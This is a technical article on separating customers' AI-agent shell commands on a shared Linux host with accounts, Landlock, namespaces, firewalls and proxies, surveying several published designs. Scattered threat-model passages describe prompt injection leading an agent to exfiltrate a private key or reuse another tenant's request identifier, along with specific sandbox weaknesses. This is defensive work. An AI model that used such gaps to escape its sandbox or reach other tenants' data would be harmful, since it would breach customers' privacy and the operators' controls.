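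For customer 1041, a small launcher would first create a ruleset that names the kinds of access to deny by default, such as reading, writing and listing. It would then add exceptions for reading files and running programs under `/usr`, and for reading and writing files under `/srv/work/1041`. Most programs also need a few files from directories such as `/etc`. The launcher would set `no_new_privs`, apply the ruleset to itself and start bash. Recent versions of `setpriv` can do this with the `--landlock-access` and `--landlock-rule` options.

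The kernel then allows an access only if both the ruleset and the ordinary permissions allow it. If customer 1014's agent sets its whole workspace to 0777, the permission bits give UID 10001 access, but no rule covers the path, so `cat` still prints "Permission denied". Neither customer can lift this restriction. All child processes inherit it, and Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the feature's documentation, that a restricted process can add restrictions but never remove one.

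The exceptions have to be narrow. Within one ruleset, a rule can only add access, so if a rule allows reading under `/srv/work`, Landlock would allow reads in every workspace, and no second rule could exclude one. Landlock also doesn't yet control `chmod` or `stat`, the call that returns a file's size, owner and dates. A restricted command can still loosen the mode of its own workspace, and any process without a ruleset could then read it, so the service should apply Landlock to every tenant's commands and also keep the root-owned parent. Files that the process opened before the restriction stay open.

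*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that applies Landlock and a system-call filter to AI agents' commands. The tool adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, most of them on files, and every result matched the policy. In two of the checks, a process with permission for a private directory could read it and a neighbouring process without permission couldn't. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they weren't attempts to break out. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM where tenants may be hostile, because Landlock can't protect against flaws in the kernel that enforces it.

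### Unix sockets under Landlock

A Unix socket lets programs on the same machine communicate. Sockets matter for file access because a restricted process might use one to get an unrestricted process to open a file or run a program for it. Some sockets have a path in the file system, and others, called abstract sockets, have only a name that the kernel keeps.

*Admin Hardening Options* warns that Landlock cannot block connections to Unix sockets at all, and it gives kernel 6.11 as the basis. The guide considers this a complete escape on systems that run a service manager for each user, because the restricted process can ask that manager to start a program without the restrictions. It tells administrators to switch those managers off. The warning was right for that kernel, but Landlock has since gained both missing controls:

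| Linux version | Landlock interface version | Unix sockets it can block |
|---|---|---|
| 5.13 to 6.11 | 1 to 5 | none |
| 6.12 to 7.0 | 6 to 8 | abstract sockets |
| 7.1 and later | 9 and later | abstract sockets and sockets with a path |

Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) added the control for sockets with a path. Torvalds released Linux 7.1 on 14 June 2026, according to *Linux Kernel 7.1 Final Released* (sk, 2026). Many servers run older kernels, which still lack this control.

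Landlock denies only the kinds of access that a ruleset lists, so upgrading the kernel isn't enough to restrict sockets. A launcher written for an older version leaves them open until its developer adds the new restrictions. For sockets with a path, rules can make exceptions for particular directories, so a tenant could still reach a proxy it needs. The restriction on abstract sockets allows no exceptions. Neither restriction blocks connections between processes under the same ruleset, so a tenant's own programs can still connect to each other.

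Salaün's sample code drops any restriction that the running kernel doesn't support and applies the rest. This suits an application that restricts itself as a precaution, but is a bad choice for a service that relies on the restriction to separate customers. Wang and Zheng's tool won't start if the interface version is below 6. A service that needs to block sockets that have a path should require version 9.

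### Private mount namespaces

The service can use a mount namespace to hide the other workspaces from the command. Mounting attaches a file system, or an existing directory, at a chosen path, and a mount namespace is a private set of these attachments. While the child process is still running as root, it creates a new namespace and stops its mounts from also appearing on the host. It then builds a file tree containing the system's programs (read-only) and customer 1041's workspace. It switches to UID 10001 only after making that tree its root directory.

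For a command in this tree, `/srv/work/1014` doesn't exist. If the command tries to open it, the kernel returns "No such file or directory", rather than the "Permission denied" that file permissions and Landlock produce. The modes that customer 1014's agent sets on its files don't matter, because the command has no path to them. A mount namespace can also hide sockets that have a path, including on kernels too old for Landlock to block them. Hiding directories doesn't affect abstract sockets, because they have no path.

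A process needs the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability to change mounts or enter another mount namespace, and the tenant account doesn't have it. If the command creates a user namespace, it gains the capability there and can add mounts in a copy of the mount tree. But the kernel locks the inherited mounts, so the command can't remove one to reach the files underneath. The command also can't enter the host's mount namespace. *Security Policy* explains that this would require the capability outside the command's own user namespace.

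Bubblewrap, a common tool for building such trees, normally creates a user namespace first so that it can work without root. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks this by default, according to *Admin Hardening Options*. A supervisor that already runs as root can create the mount namespace directly, so the restriction doesn't affect it.

The launcher must not pass the command an open descriptor for a directory outside the new tree, because the command could open paths relative to that directory instead of the root. The launcher should also mount a `/proc` that shows only the command's own processes, which requires a separate process namespace. In the host's `/proc`, each process's entry includes a link to its root directory, and the command could follow the link of another process with the same UID to reach the host's file tree. The command would still have only UID 10001's permissions there, so it could not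 open customer 1014's workspace unless somebody had loosened the workspace's mode.

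## Published systems that use separate accounts

Several companies and one research-computing project have published designs that give agents their own accounts. Some separate customers, while others separate colleagues, agents working for the same customer, or an agent from the person who uses it. The people who built or proposed these systems wrote all the descriptions. They explain how the method fits into a working product and which problems the builders ran into, but none of them report how many commands the system has run or how many files have leaked, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

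### Sankar's five layers

Sankar's agent answers customers' questions about their data, most of which isn't in files. The model writes `curl` commands to request the data from his company's internal APIs, filters the replies with `jq`, and saves intermediate results in the workspace. Only one of the five layers uses file permissions, and a command with the wrong tenant identifier could fetch another customer's data without opening any of that customer's files.

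The first layer is the prompt, which tells the model to write the variable `$TENANT_ID` instead of an actual identifier and to leave authentication to the system. The second layer is the pattern checks on the command's text. They look for foreign paths and identifiers, commands that give `TENANT_ID` a new value, and dataset numbers that don't belong to the request. When a check blocks a command, the system sends the model an explanation and adds one to a counter.

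Separate accounts make up the third layer. Each account's name is `tenant_` followed by the first 12 hexadecimal digits of a SHA-256 hash, a long, random-looking number computed from the tenant's identity. Two tenants could get the same 12 digits, but with 50,000 tenants the chance of at least one clash is about 4 in a million, because there are about 1.25 × 10⁹ pairs of tenants and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible names. With six digits, the same number of tenants would produce about 75 clashes. These estimates assume that tenants can't choose the identifiers that go into the hash, since a tenant who could might search for a match.

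If a clash did happen, `useradd` would refuse to create the second account, and Sankar's code would log the error rather than let the two tenants share an account. The code has to handle this refusal carefully, because `useradd` also refuses when a returning tenant's account already exists, for example after the supervisor has restarted and lost its list of accounts.

`useradd` also assigns the UIDs, in sequence, from a range of 10000 to 60000, which allows 50,000 tenants in one container. Most Linux distributions start ordinary accounts at 1000, so the service has to configure the lower limit. The firewall rules apply only to UIDs in the tenant range, so an account created below it would have unrestricted network access. Sankar's test checklist includes confirming that tenant UIDs start at 10000.

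The supervisor creates a new workspace for every request, at a path like `/tmp/sandbox/tenants/<hash>/<request>/`. The directory belongs to the tenant's account and has mode 0700. The supervisor deletes it when the request ends, even after an error, and a background job removes any left behind by a crash. All of a tenant's requests run under the same account, so the permissions don't separate them from one another. Because workspaces are deleted, a directory with the wrong mode would expose only the requests then in progress.

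### The proxy and the firewall

The fourth layer protects the data behind the APIs. A proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on, runs inside the supervisor and listens on port 9191 of the local machine. When a customer's request arrives, the supervisor generates a random request identifier with about 72 bits of randomness. It stores the customer's real tenant identifier and access token under that identifier in its own memory. An API call then goes through these steps:

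1. The model writes a `curl` command addressed to the proxy.
2. A small script that takes the place of `curl` adds the request identifier as a header, then starts the real `curl`.
3. The proxy looks up the identifier and finds the tenant and token stored under it.
4. It replaces whatever tenant identifier the command contained with the stored one.
5. It removes any authorisation header that the command supplied, adds the stored token and forwards the call.

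The model can bypass the script by calling `/usr/bin/curl` directly or using Python, but the proxy still rejects calls that have a missing, unknown or expired request identifier, as well as calls to paths outside four known parts of the API. The identifier is in the command's environment, so the scheme relies on other tenants being unable to read it there.

Sankar calls the replacement of the tenant identifier the strongest invariant in the system. The proxy overwrites every identifier, correct or not, so it doesn't need to detect suspicious ones. This works because his APIs take the tenant from a query parameter, which the proxy can find and replace. Dataset numbers appear in the path, and in the published design only the pattern checks cover them, so the API has to reject requests for datasets that don't belong to the token's owner.

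The fifth layer is a set of rules for `iptables`, a Linux firewall tool that can select traffic by the UID of the process that sent it:

| Sender | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any UID from 10000 to 60000 | port 9191 on the local machine | allowed |
| Any UID from 10000 to 60000 | any other local port | logged and dropped |
| Any UID from 10000 to 60000 | the internal network or the internet | logged and dropped |
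| The supervisor, as root | anywhere | allowed |

The firewall needs separate accounts to distinguish the model's commands from the supervisor by UID. The rules also prevent one tenant's command from connecting to a server that another tenant has started on a local port. `iptables` filters only IPv4, so a container with an IPv6 address needs the same rules in `ip6tables`. A setuid-root program sends its traffic as root, so a tenant who can start one with network functions may get past the firewall. The no_new_privs flag prevents this, but `runuser` doesn't set it.

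Sankar counts blocked commands, corrected tenant identifiers and dropped connections, and plans an alert whenever a counter rises above zero. He gives no figures from these counters. The counters don't include file accesses that the kernel refused, so an agent that repeatedly tried to open other tenants' directories would raise no alert unless the pattern checks matched the paths.

### Colleagues in one container

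Open Terminal, Open WebUI's shell service, has a multi-user mode much like the one in the GitHub proposal. Open WebUI promised "kernel-enforced isolation between users" in the notes for the release that introduced the mode, *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.11.0*. The users share a container. The server identifies each user from a header that Open WebUI adds to each request. Open WebUI didn't protect that identity against forgery before its own version 0.10.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-59224* (2026). On a user's first visit, the server runs `useradd` and creates a home directory with mode 0700. It then uses `sudo -u` to run that user's commands, file operations and terminal sessions.

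The server therefore needs root or a way to get it. Open WebUI's *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.11.20* lets the server run either as root or under an ordinary account that can use `sudo`.

The home directories originally had mode 0700, so the server had to start a separate program under the user's account each time it read a file there. Open WebUI's *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.11.2* replaced those programs with file reads in the server's own code. This code ran under the server's account, which couldn't enter the homes, so the developers changed the mode to 0750 and added the server to each user's group. Saving files then caused a similar problem. Open WebUI's *fix* (2026), released on 24 March 2026 as version 0.11.29, made users' files writable by the group, as their directories already were.

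Other users still can't enter a home directory, because they don't belong to its group. But the server's account can now read and write every home directory. If a bug makes the server open the wrong user's path, the kernel will no longer block it, so only the server's own code can catch the mistake.

Version 0.11.2 also gave the Python executable the capability CAP_SETGID, so that the server could pick up new group memberships while running. Any account that runs a file with a capability gets that capability. If users' commands can start the same copy of Python, they can therefore join other groups, including those that give access to other users' home directories. A service that needs this capability should keep a separate copy of Python that only the server's account can run, and start users' commands with no_new_privs.

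Replacing the container caused another problem, because the home directories can survive on a mounted volume while the list of accounts is lost. `useradd` then assigns UIDs in the order in which people return. Suppose Alice had UID 1001 and Bob had 1002. If Bob returns first, he gets 1001, which still owns Alice's home directory. Open WebUI's *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.11.5* corrects the ownership of a home directory just after creating its user's account. With that fix alone, Bob could still open Alice's files until she returned. Deriving each UID from a permanent record of users would avoid the problem.

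The developers later gave users access to Docker, the software that runs the containers. Programs control Docker through a Unix socket, which an administrator can make available inside Open Terminal. At first, only the default account belonged to the group allowed to use the socket, so Docker didn't work for the separate accounts. Since Open WebUI's *github open-webui/open-terminal v0.11.22*, every new account joins the group automatically. Anyone who can use the socket can have Docker start a container with the host's whole file system attached, so separate accounts no longer protect any user's files on installations where the socket is available.

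Open WebUI's *Security Best Practices* now describes the mode much more modestly than the first release notes did. It calls the mode a "workspace split" that keeps people and their agents out of each other's files while they work. All users share the kernel, the process list and the network, and any account could gain root inside the container. Open WebUI therefore recommends the mode only where all users are equally trusted.

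Open WebUI sells Terminals, which gives each user a separate container. The *synmc* revision of Open WebUI's documentation recommends Terminals for production and for untrusted users, and the built-in mode for small trusted teams. When Terminals runs on Docker, the program that creates the containers needs access to the Docker socket, so an attacker who took over that program could reach any container on the host. Open WebUI suggests a filter that lets the program make only the requests it needs.

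Some products with a multi-user mode don't separate users' files. OpenClaw lets several people operate one agent and labels each session with its creator's name. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* warns that these labels are only a convenience, because anyone who can operate the agent can make it do anything it is able to do. People who must not see each other's files need separate agents or separate hosts.

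### Several agents of one customer

Vercel, a hosting company, uses accounts only to separate agents that belong to the same customer. A customer of its Sandbox product rents a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which separates that customer from others and can run several agents. Vercel's *Run isolated AI agents in one sandbox* explains how to give each agent a Linux account. In its example, a researcher agent, a coder agent and a reviewer agent work on the same project. The reviewer can read the specification in a shared directory but can't open the coder's private files.

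Each home directory has mode 0770, which gives full access to its owner and group. The only other account in that group is the sandbox's default account, which the customer's application normally uses to read files. Other agents have no access. If an agent changes one of its files to mode 0600, the default account can no longer read it, but the application still can by acting as the agent. The application can also run any command as root by setting an option called `sudo`. A developer who passes the model's tool calls to the sandbox should hard-code this option in the application, because a model that could set it could read every agent's files.

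Agents share files through groups. Each group has a directory under `/shared` that only its members can enter, and new files there belong to the group. When the application removes an agent from a group, the change affects only commands started afterwards. Processes already running keep their copy of the old group list until they exit, so Vercel advises restarting long-running ones if the agent has to lose access at once.

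In *feat(sandbox): add multi-user and group management*, cramforce built this feature entirely from existing commands run through `sudo`, without changing the sandbox service itself. An automated reviewer found that the first version put the working directory's name, unquoted, into a string that bash executed, so a specially chosen name could have run as a command. The reviewer and a developer settled on passing the name to `sudo` as a separate argument and having `sudo` change the directory itself, without a shell. Vercel also restricts account and group names to lower-case letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so that nobody can hide a command in one.

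### Why Codex on Windows needed its own accounts

OpenAI's Codex runs on a programmer's own computer, so it has no other customers' files to protect. Its restrictions are meant to keep the agent from changing files outside the project or using the internet without permission. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that ran commands under the programmer's own account and tried to enforce both limits without administrator rights.

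This worked for files. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and a program can invent a SID that belongs to no real user. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it write access to the project directory. It then started each command with a restricted token, a record of the process's identity that makes Windows check every write twice. Both the programmer's account and at least one SID on a short list that includes `sandbox-write` must have permission to write. The command could therefore read whatever the programmer could, but could change few files outside the project.

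Network access was harder to control. The first version set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and it put fake SSH programs ahead of the real ones. Any program that ignored these settings could still open a connection. Windows Firewall would have blocked the connection properly, but it can't recognise a process by an invented SID in its token. The rules it does offer would have blocked too much or too little:

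| Rule based on | Effect |
|---|---|
| the programmer's account | would also cut off the programmer's own browser and email |
| the program `codex.exe` | wouldn't cover Git, Python or other programs that Codex starts |
| the program `python.exe` | would block Python for the programmer too |
| a port or address | would block one kind of traffic for every program and leave the rest open |

Wiesen and his colleagues created two accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first and does not restrict the second. Sankar's firewall also selects commands by the account that runs them.

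Codex needs administrator rights only during setup, to create the accounts and rules. The setup program encrypts the new accounts' passwords and stores them where those accounts can't read them. `codex.exe`, running under the programmer's account, uses the sandbox account's password to start a small helper under that account. The helper creates the restricted token and starts the model's command with it. OpenAI needed the helper because Windows wouldn't reliably let `codex.exe` start a process with another user's restricted token.

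Windows doesn't let one user read another's profile directory, which usually holds documents, settings and often the programmer's projects, so commands running under the new sandbox accounts failed at simple reads. Codex is supposed to be able to read nearly everything its user can, because a coding agent needs the user's tools and settings. The setup program therefore gives the sandbox accounts permission to read the user's profile directory and the main Windows and program directories. OpenAI's *Windows* also describes a command that gives the sandbox read access to one more directory for the rest of the session.

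A separate account limits what commands can read only if nobody grants the access back. OpenAI deliberately granted it back, which may be reasonable on a single user's computer. But a prompt injection could lead the model to run a command that prints a private key from the profile directory. The firewall wouldn't stop the key from leaving the computer, because `codex.exe` runs under the programmer's own account and sends the command's output to the model in the cloud. A service that used this design to separate customers, and kept the added read permissions, would have firewall rules for each account but no protection against commands reading other customers' files.

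Loose permissions elsewhere on the computer can also weaken the limits on writing. The token's list of SIDs includes the group Everyone, so a command can change files in any folder that Everyone may write to. Codex warns about such folders, and OpenAI advises removing Everyone's write permission where possible.

If a company's policy forbids creating local accounts or firewall rules, Codex falls back to its earlier design without separate accounts, which OpenAI describes as weaker but still useful. For one programmer, this is better than no restrictions. A service with many customers should refuse to run commands if it can't create a separate account, because a shared one would remove the separation between customers.

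### Agent accounts on research clusters

On a university's computing cluster, many researchers log in to the same machines, and a coding agent normally runs under the account of the researcher who started it. *Admin Hardening Options* proposes a second account for the agent. For example, the researcher `alice` would run her agent as `alice_ai`, which has its own UID. The agent could then no longer read her SSH keys or cloud credentials, as long as the permissions on those files exclude other users.

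Alice joins the agent's private group, but the agent doesn't join hers. The agent belongs to `mylab_ai`, a group for all the agents of one laboratory, which gives it read access to the laboratory's shared data. Agents can also share files through this group, so the proposal separates one researcher's agent from another's less strongly than it separates an agent from its user's private files. Administrators keep root access, which neither Alice nor her agent needs.

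A separate UID is useful for more than file permissions here too. The cluster's job scheduler could limit each agent account, for example to 64 processor cores, two graphics processors and ten jobs at once. The kernel's audit system could record every file the agent opens, every program it starts, and the refused file accesses that Sankar's counters leave out. If the agent ran as `alice`, her actions and the agent's would be indistinguishable in the log.

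The proposed firewall is much more permissive than Sankar's. It blocks SSH, internal networks and the address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, but allows ordinary web traffic to the rest of the internet because research agents have to read papers and install software. The guide's author acknowledges that a determined agent could send data out over any permitted HTTPS connection, rates introducing these accounts as high-effort, and says that no security professional has formally reviewed the recommendations. The guide is a plan, so it offers no evidence about how the accounts would work in daily use.

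### Job users in AWS Deadline Cloud

Services also use separate accounts for work that involves no AI. Deadline Cloud, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distributes jobs such as rendering film images across many computers. Customers place jobs in queues, and AWS's *Run jobs as dedicated OS users* explains how to give each queue its own account and group. A non-AI program called the worker agent starts the jobs. For each session, it creates a working directory that only the worker agent's account and the queue's group can enter, and it restricts access to the queue's AWS credentials in the same way.

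Assigning an account to a queue is optional. If a queue has none, its jobs run under the worker agent's account, which can use `sudo` to act as any queue's user. A job from that queue can therefore reach every other queue's files and credentials, which is more access than a job from any correctly configured queue has. A supervisor for AI agents could have the same flaw if it started a command even when its account lookup returned nothing, so the launcher should treat a missing UID as an error.

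On computers that AWS manages, all of a customer's jobs run under one account. Each of these computers serves only one customer, who can separate queues by assigning them to different groups of computers. AWS also recommends using different groups of computers for any workload that needs stronger separation than user accounts on a shared kernel can provide.

### Hard guarantees and equally trusted users

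Sankar and Open WebUI both run commands under separate accounts inside one container, yet they describe the result very differently. Sankar attributes "hard security guarantees" to his last three layers. Open WebUI tells administrators not to use its mode between people who need protection from each other. Part of the difference comes from the systems themselves:

| | Sankar's service | Open Terminal's multi-user mode |
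|---|---|---|
| Who writes the commands | the model, to answer a customer's question | the model, or a user typing in a terminal |
| What the directories hold | intermediate results, deleted after each request | home directories that users keep |
| Who else can open them | the supervisor, as root | root, and the server's account through its groups |
| What commands can reach over the network | one port, which belongs to the proxy | the shared network, unless an administrator restricts it |
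| Whom the builders mainly worry about | a model that errs or follows injected text | a user who wants another user's files |

In Sankar's system, a customer who wanted to attack other customers would have to persuade the model to write the commands, would find few files at any one time, and would have no direct route to the internet. An Open Terminal user can type commands directly into a shell that may have internet access, and can take their time looking for weaknesses.

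The kernel enforces the file permissions and the firewall but not the proxy, although Sankar says the guarantees come from all three layers (the third, fourth and fifth) because they are "kernel-enforced". The proxy is ordinary code in his Node.js process, and a mistake in how it reads a request could send the wrong tenant's identifier to the API. He also counts all three layers as independent protections against a `curl` command with the wrong tenant identifier, but file permissions don't apply to an API request, and the firewall only ensures that the request goes through the proxy. If the prompt and the pattern checks fail, only the proxy corrects the mistake, by replacing the identifier.

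The rest of the disagreement concerns the kernel. Sankar thinks it is safer to rely on the kernel being correct than on his own code anticipating every command. That is sensible when the threat is a model that makes mistakes, but Open WebUI has to consider users who might deliberately exploit a flaw in the kernel or in a program that runs as root. Sankar recognises this threat too, and lists kernel exploits and container escapes among the reasons for evaluating gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's kernel requests itself.

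Open WebUI's warning would also apply to his service if a customer turned hostile, because his customers share a kernel and a container whose supervisor runs as root. His design suits a company that knows its customers and is mainly worried about the model's mistakes. A service that lets anyone sign up can't trust its customers as much, so it should follow Open WebUI's advice to give each of them at least a separate container.

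## What accounts on one host can still learn about each other

An owner-only workspace stops customer 1041's commands from accessing customer 1014's files, but both customers' commands still run on the same machine. Whatever the workspace permissions, the commands appear in the same list of processes, use the same network addresses and compete for the same processors and memory.

Supercomputer operators have long had the same problem, because many researchers log in to the same machines and run programs they wrote themselves. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) describe how MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps users of its high-performance computing (HPC) systems apart. They decided that trying to make users' code safer was hopeless, because much of it is an early "version 0" with bugs and no security, and universities get a new class of students every autumn.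 They instead changed the system to confine the damage from a bad program to the account that runs it. For example, root owns every home directory and only the user's private group can enter it, similar to the root-owned parent directory described earlier.

A model's commands are also unreviewed code, so much of the laboratory's approach applies to agents. But the description of that approach comes from the people who run the system, and it gives no count of leaks before or after the changes.

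### What /proc shows by default

For each running process, Linux provides a directory in `/proc` named after the process's number. Tools such as `ps` get their information there. By default, everybody may access all of these directories, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc(5)*, but the kernel protects some of the files in them:

| Entry in the process's directory | Contents | Can another tenant read it by default? |
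|---|---|---|
| `cmdline` | the program's name and all its arguments | yes |
| `status` | its UIDs, GIDs and memory use, among other things | yes |
| `environ` | the environment it started with | no |
| `cwd` and `fd` | its working directory and open files | no |
| `mem` | its memory | no |

For the last three rows, the kernel makes the same kind of check as when one process tries to debug another. Unless the reading process has a special capability, its UID and GID must match the other process's real, effective and saved IDs. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) confirms this kind of check for the environment, and *docs,procfs*, a 2025 patch to the kernel's documentation, describes a stricter version for memory. Customer 1041's processes can therefore read each other's environments but not those of customer 1014 or the supervisor.

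The kernel also protects a process that is partway through the switch from root. After the supervisor's child has changed to UID 10001, but before it has started bash, its memory may still hold a copy of the supervisor's secrets. A background process left over from customer 1041's last request has the same UID and would pass the comparison. The kernel normally prevents it from reading that memory by clearing an attribute called "dumpable" when a process changes its effective UID. While the attribute is off, root owns the files in the process's `/proc` directory, as the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)* explains, and the debugging check fails for other unprivileged processes. The same page says that a program may want to turn the attribute back on after changing its IDs, but a supervisor's child shouldn't do that before it starts bash.

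Any tenant can read the command lines of other tenants' running processes. The supervisor runs `bash -c "$COMMAND"`, so the full text of the model's command is in bash's arguments. If the model writes `grep "Nakamura" payroll.csv`, any tenant can read the name Nakamura and the file name while the command runs.

A model can cause this kind of leak by accident. When a command seems to hang, the model may run `ps aux`, which lists every process on the machine with its arguments. The supervisor then passes the list to the model, including whatever was in other customers' commands. The kernel normally allows this, and a filter that checks commands for other customers' paths would not catch `ps aux` because the command contains no paths.

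Supervisors should keep secrets out of arguments too. The `setpriv` command shown earlier passes `SHELL=/bin/bash` to `env` as an argument. A secret passed the same way would be visible in the arguments of `setpriv`, and then of `env`, until bash replaced `env`. It is safer for the supervisor to build a clean environment itself, pass it directly when it starts `setpriv`, and leave out `--reset-env`. Open WebUI similarly advises administrators to keep its API key off the command line in production.

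### Account names

Every account can read `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts, because ordinary programs use it to turn UIDs into names. A service that names accounts after its customers therefore shows each customer who the others are.

Sankar's hashed names are better, but they don't fully hide who the customers are. A tenant who suspects that `acme-corp` is a customer can compute the hash of that identifier and look for it in the list. Since the accounts last as long as the container, a match shows that the company has used the service through this container. Random names or a hash that also depends on a secret key would prevent this. A service that gives each command a private mount namespace can also supply an `/etc/passwd` that lists only that tenant's account and the system accounts.

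### A request identifier on curl's command line

In Sankar's service, a visible command line might expose another customer's data. This is an inference from his description and from curl's source code. He doesn't report any such leak.

Sankar's wrapper script passes the request identifier to the real `curl` in an argument such as `-H "X-Request-Id: xK9mP2qR4wNz"`, and the proxy uses the identifier to find the tenant and access token. Sankar notes that any process under the tenant's account can read the identifier from its environment, but he considers this harmless because the identifier gives access only to that tenant's own data.

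That is true as long as only the right tenant has the identifier. In the published design, the proxy accepts an active identifier from any caller, and the firewall lets every tenant account reach the proxy's port. If one of customer 1041's processes sent customer 1014's identifier, the proxy would add customer 1014's token, set the tenant to 1014 and return customer 1014's data.

Customer 1041 could see the identifier for as long as curl was running, because curl doesn't blank the value of `-H`. A running program can overwrite its own arguments in memory, and `cmdline` then shows the new text, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)* (2026). curl does this to blank the values of options such as `--user`, `--pass` and `--oauth2-bearer`, which have a flag for it in the option table in curl's *tool_getparam.c*. `--header`, the long form of `-H`, doesn't have the flag.

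This behaviour is deliberate. Booth (2021), in *How to stop bearer tokens leaking*, asked curl's mailing list how to hide a token passed with `-H`. The answer was to use `--oauth2-bearer`, and the developers soon extended blanking to that option. When the change was discussed on curl's issue tracker, one participant pointed out that if curl blanked everything, all its processes would look the same in a list, and nobody could tell which one to kill. Others objected to any blanking, because the secret is still visible briefly after the program starts.

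Sankar says that API calls usually take 100 milliseconds or more, and each call exposes the identifier in the process list for about that long. The identifier then remains valid until the customer's whole request ends, which may be many commands later. It is random, which makes it hard to guess but doesn't stop another account from reading it. A model is unlikely to copy an identifier from a process list into an API call by mistake, but a hostile tenant or a model following injected text could do so.

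The workspace's path also ends in a request identifier, apparently the same one, so the identifier may appear in other programs' arguments too. When the model writes `jq . "$WORKSPACE/data.json"`, the shell puts the full path into the arguments of `jq`. Changing only the header would not fix this, so the directory should have a name unrelated to the identifier.

There are two ways to keep the header's value out of the arguments. Since version 7.55.0, curl can read headers from a file or from standard input, according to curl's *header.md*. A file in the workspace is the better choice, because the model's own command may need standard input. Since version 8.3.0, curl can also insert a variable's contents into an option:

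```
curl --variable %REQUEST_ID \
  --expand-header "X-Request-Id: {{REQUEST_ID}}" …
```

Other tenants then see only this template. The value stays in the environment, which they can't read.

A better fix is for the proxy to check that the caller's UID belongs to the tenant stored under the identifier, so that another tenant can't use a stolen identifier. The simplest way is probably to replace the shared port with a separate Unix socket for each tenant, for example in the root-owned directory `/srv/work/1041`. Only accounts that can pass through the directory and write to the socket can connect, and the wrapper can direct curl to it with `--unix-socket`. The proxy can then identify the tenant by the socket that received the call, so the request identifier only has to distinguish between that tenant's own requests.

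### Hiding other tenants' processes

Lincoln Laboratory hides processes with `hidepid`, an option for mounting `/proc`:

| Setting | Other users' process directories | Their command lines |
|---|---|---|
| `hidepid=0`, the default | visible | readable |
| `hidepid=1` | visible, with the owner's UID | hidden |
| `hidepid=2` | invisible | hidden |

The laboratory mounts `/proc` with `hidepid=2`, which hides who owns another user's process and what it is running. A user can still find out whether a process with a particular ID exists by trying to send it a signal.

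This setting protected the laboratory from a flaw that nobody there knew about. Slurm, the program that assigns users' jobs to machines, passed a secret as an argument to another program, `xauth`, so other users on the machine could read it in `/proc`. The secret gives access to a user's graphical display. When the flaw became public as CVE-2020-27746, Prout and colleagues found that `hidepid=2` had already "effectively mitigated" it on their systems. This is only one case, but the mistake is the same as putting the request identifier on curl's command line, and it shows why a service shouldn't rely on finding every program that puts a secret in its arguments.

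Slurm's own commands could reveal much of the same information, including the names, commands and directories of other users' jobs. The laboratory blocked this with Slurm's PrivateData setting. An agent service with a job queue or a status page should check what a tenant can learn from it.

Some staff need to see all processes, for instance to find out whose job is slowing a machine down. The laboratory wrote a tool called `seepid` that lets approved support staff join a group exempt from the restriction. Linux has a mount option for naming such a group, and an agent service could run its monitoring program in that group instead of as root.

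Red Hat shows how to turn on `hidepid` by remounting `/proc`. Remounting usually fails inside an ordinary container, even for root, because container software doesn't grant the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability by default. `hidepid` also leaves general files such as `/proc/loadavg` and `/proc/meminfo` readable. The `subset=pid` mount option, available since Linux 5.8, hides those files.

A separate process namespace hides more. Processes inside it can neither see nor signal processes outside. A root supervisor with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can create one for each command with the tool `unshare`:

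```
unshare --pid --fork --mount-proc --ipc --net \
  setpriv --reuid=10001 --regid=10001 …
```

`--pid` creates the process namespace, and `--mount-proc` mounts a new `/proc` that shows only the processes in that namespace. The other two namespaces, covered below, are for shared memory and the network. The process namespace also prevents leftover background processes, because the kernel kills everything else in the namespace when its first process, here the model's bash, ends.

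Process namespaces are the better choice for an agent service because the supervisor already starts every command. `hidepid` suits the laboratory, where people log in to shared machines and start programs themselves. A service whose container platform allows neither can change its wrapper and proxy, but `ps aux` will still show other customers' commands.

### Loopback ports and abstract sockets

Programs on one machine often communicate through the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which other machines can't reach. Linux doesn't compare UIDs when one process connects to another at this address. Suppose customer 1014's agent writes a web page and starts a server on port 8000 to test it. Customer 1041's commands can open the page too, unless a firewall blocks them. Test servers often have no password, because on a personal computer nobody else could connect.

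Data can also go to the wrong customer. If customer 1041's server is already using port 8000, customer 1014's server fails to start, and customer 1014's test program may send its data to customer 1041. Prout and colleagues say their system now prevents this kind of accident, in which two users happen to pick the same port number.

Their solution is a firewall that makes its decisions by user. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, describe a version that allows a new connection if at least one of these conditions holds:

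- The same user owns the processes at both ends.
- The connecting process belongs to the listening process's primary group.
- The listening port is below 1024, which ordinary users can't open by default.
- The administrators have exempted the user at either end.

The firewall holds the first packet of each connection while a background program identifies the user at each end. The program looks up the connection's socket in the kernel, then looks for a process that has that socket open and reads the process's user and groups. If the program approves the connection, the kernel passes its later packets without another check. People who work together can share a server by starting it under their project's group.

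Long transfers showed no perceptible slowdown in the 2016 tests. A test that opened 1,000 connections per thread and sent one byte through each took about 90% longer with one to seven threads, and the slowdown grew from eight threads on. An optional library that registered sockets in advance reduced the slowdown to about 35% for up to five threads. An agent's API calls are also short connections, but the wait for the API would probably hide most of the delay.

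An agent service on one host rarely needs a firewall this elaborate. Sankar's simpler rules already stop tenants from connecting to each other's ports, but they also stop a tenant's commands from connecting to that tenant's own test server, which a coding agent often has to do.

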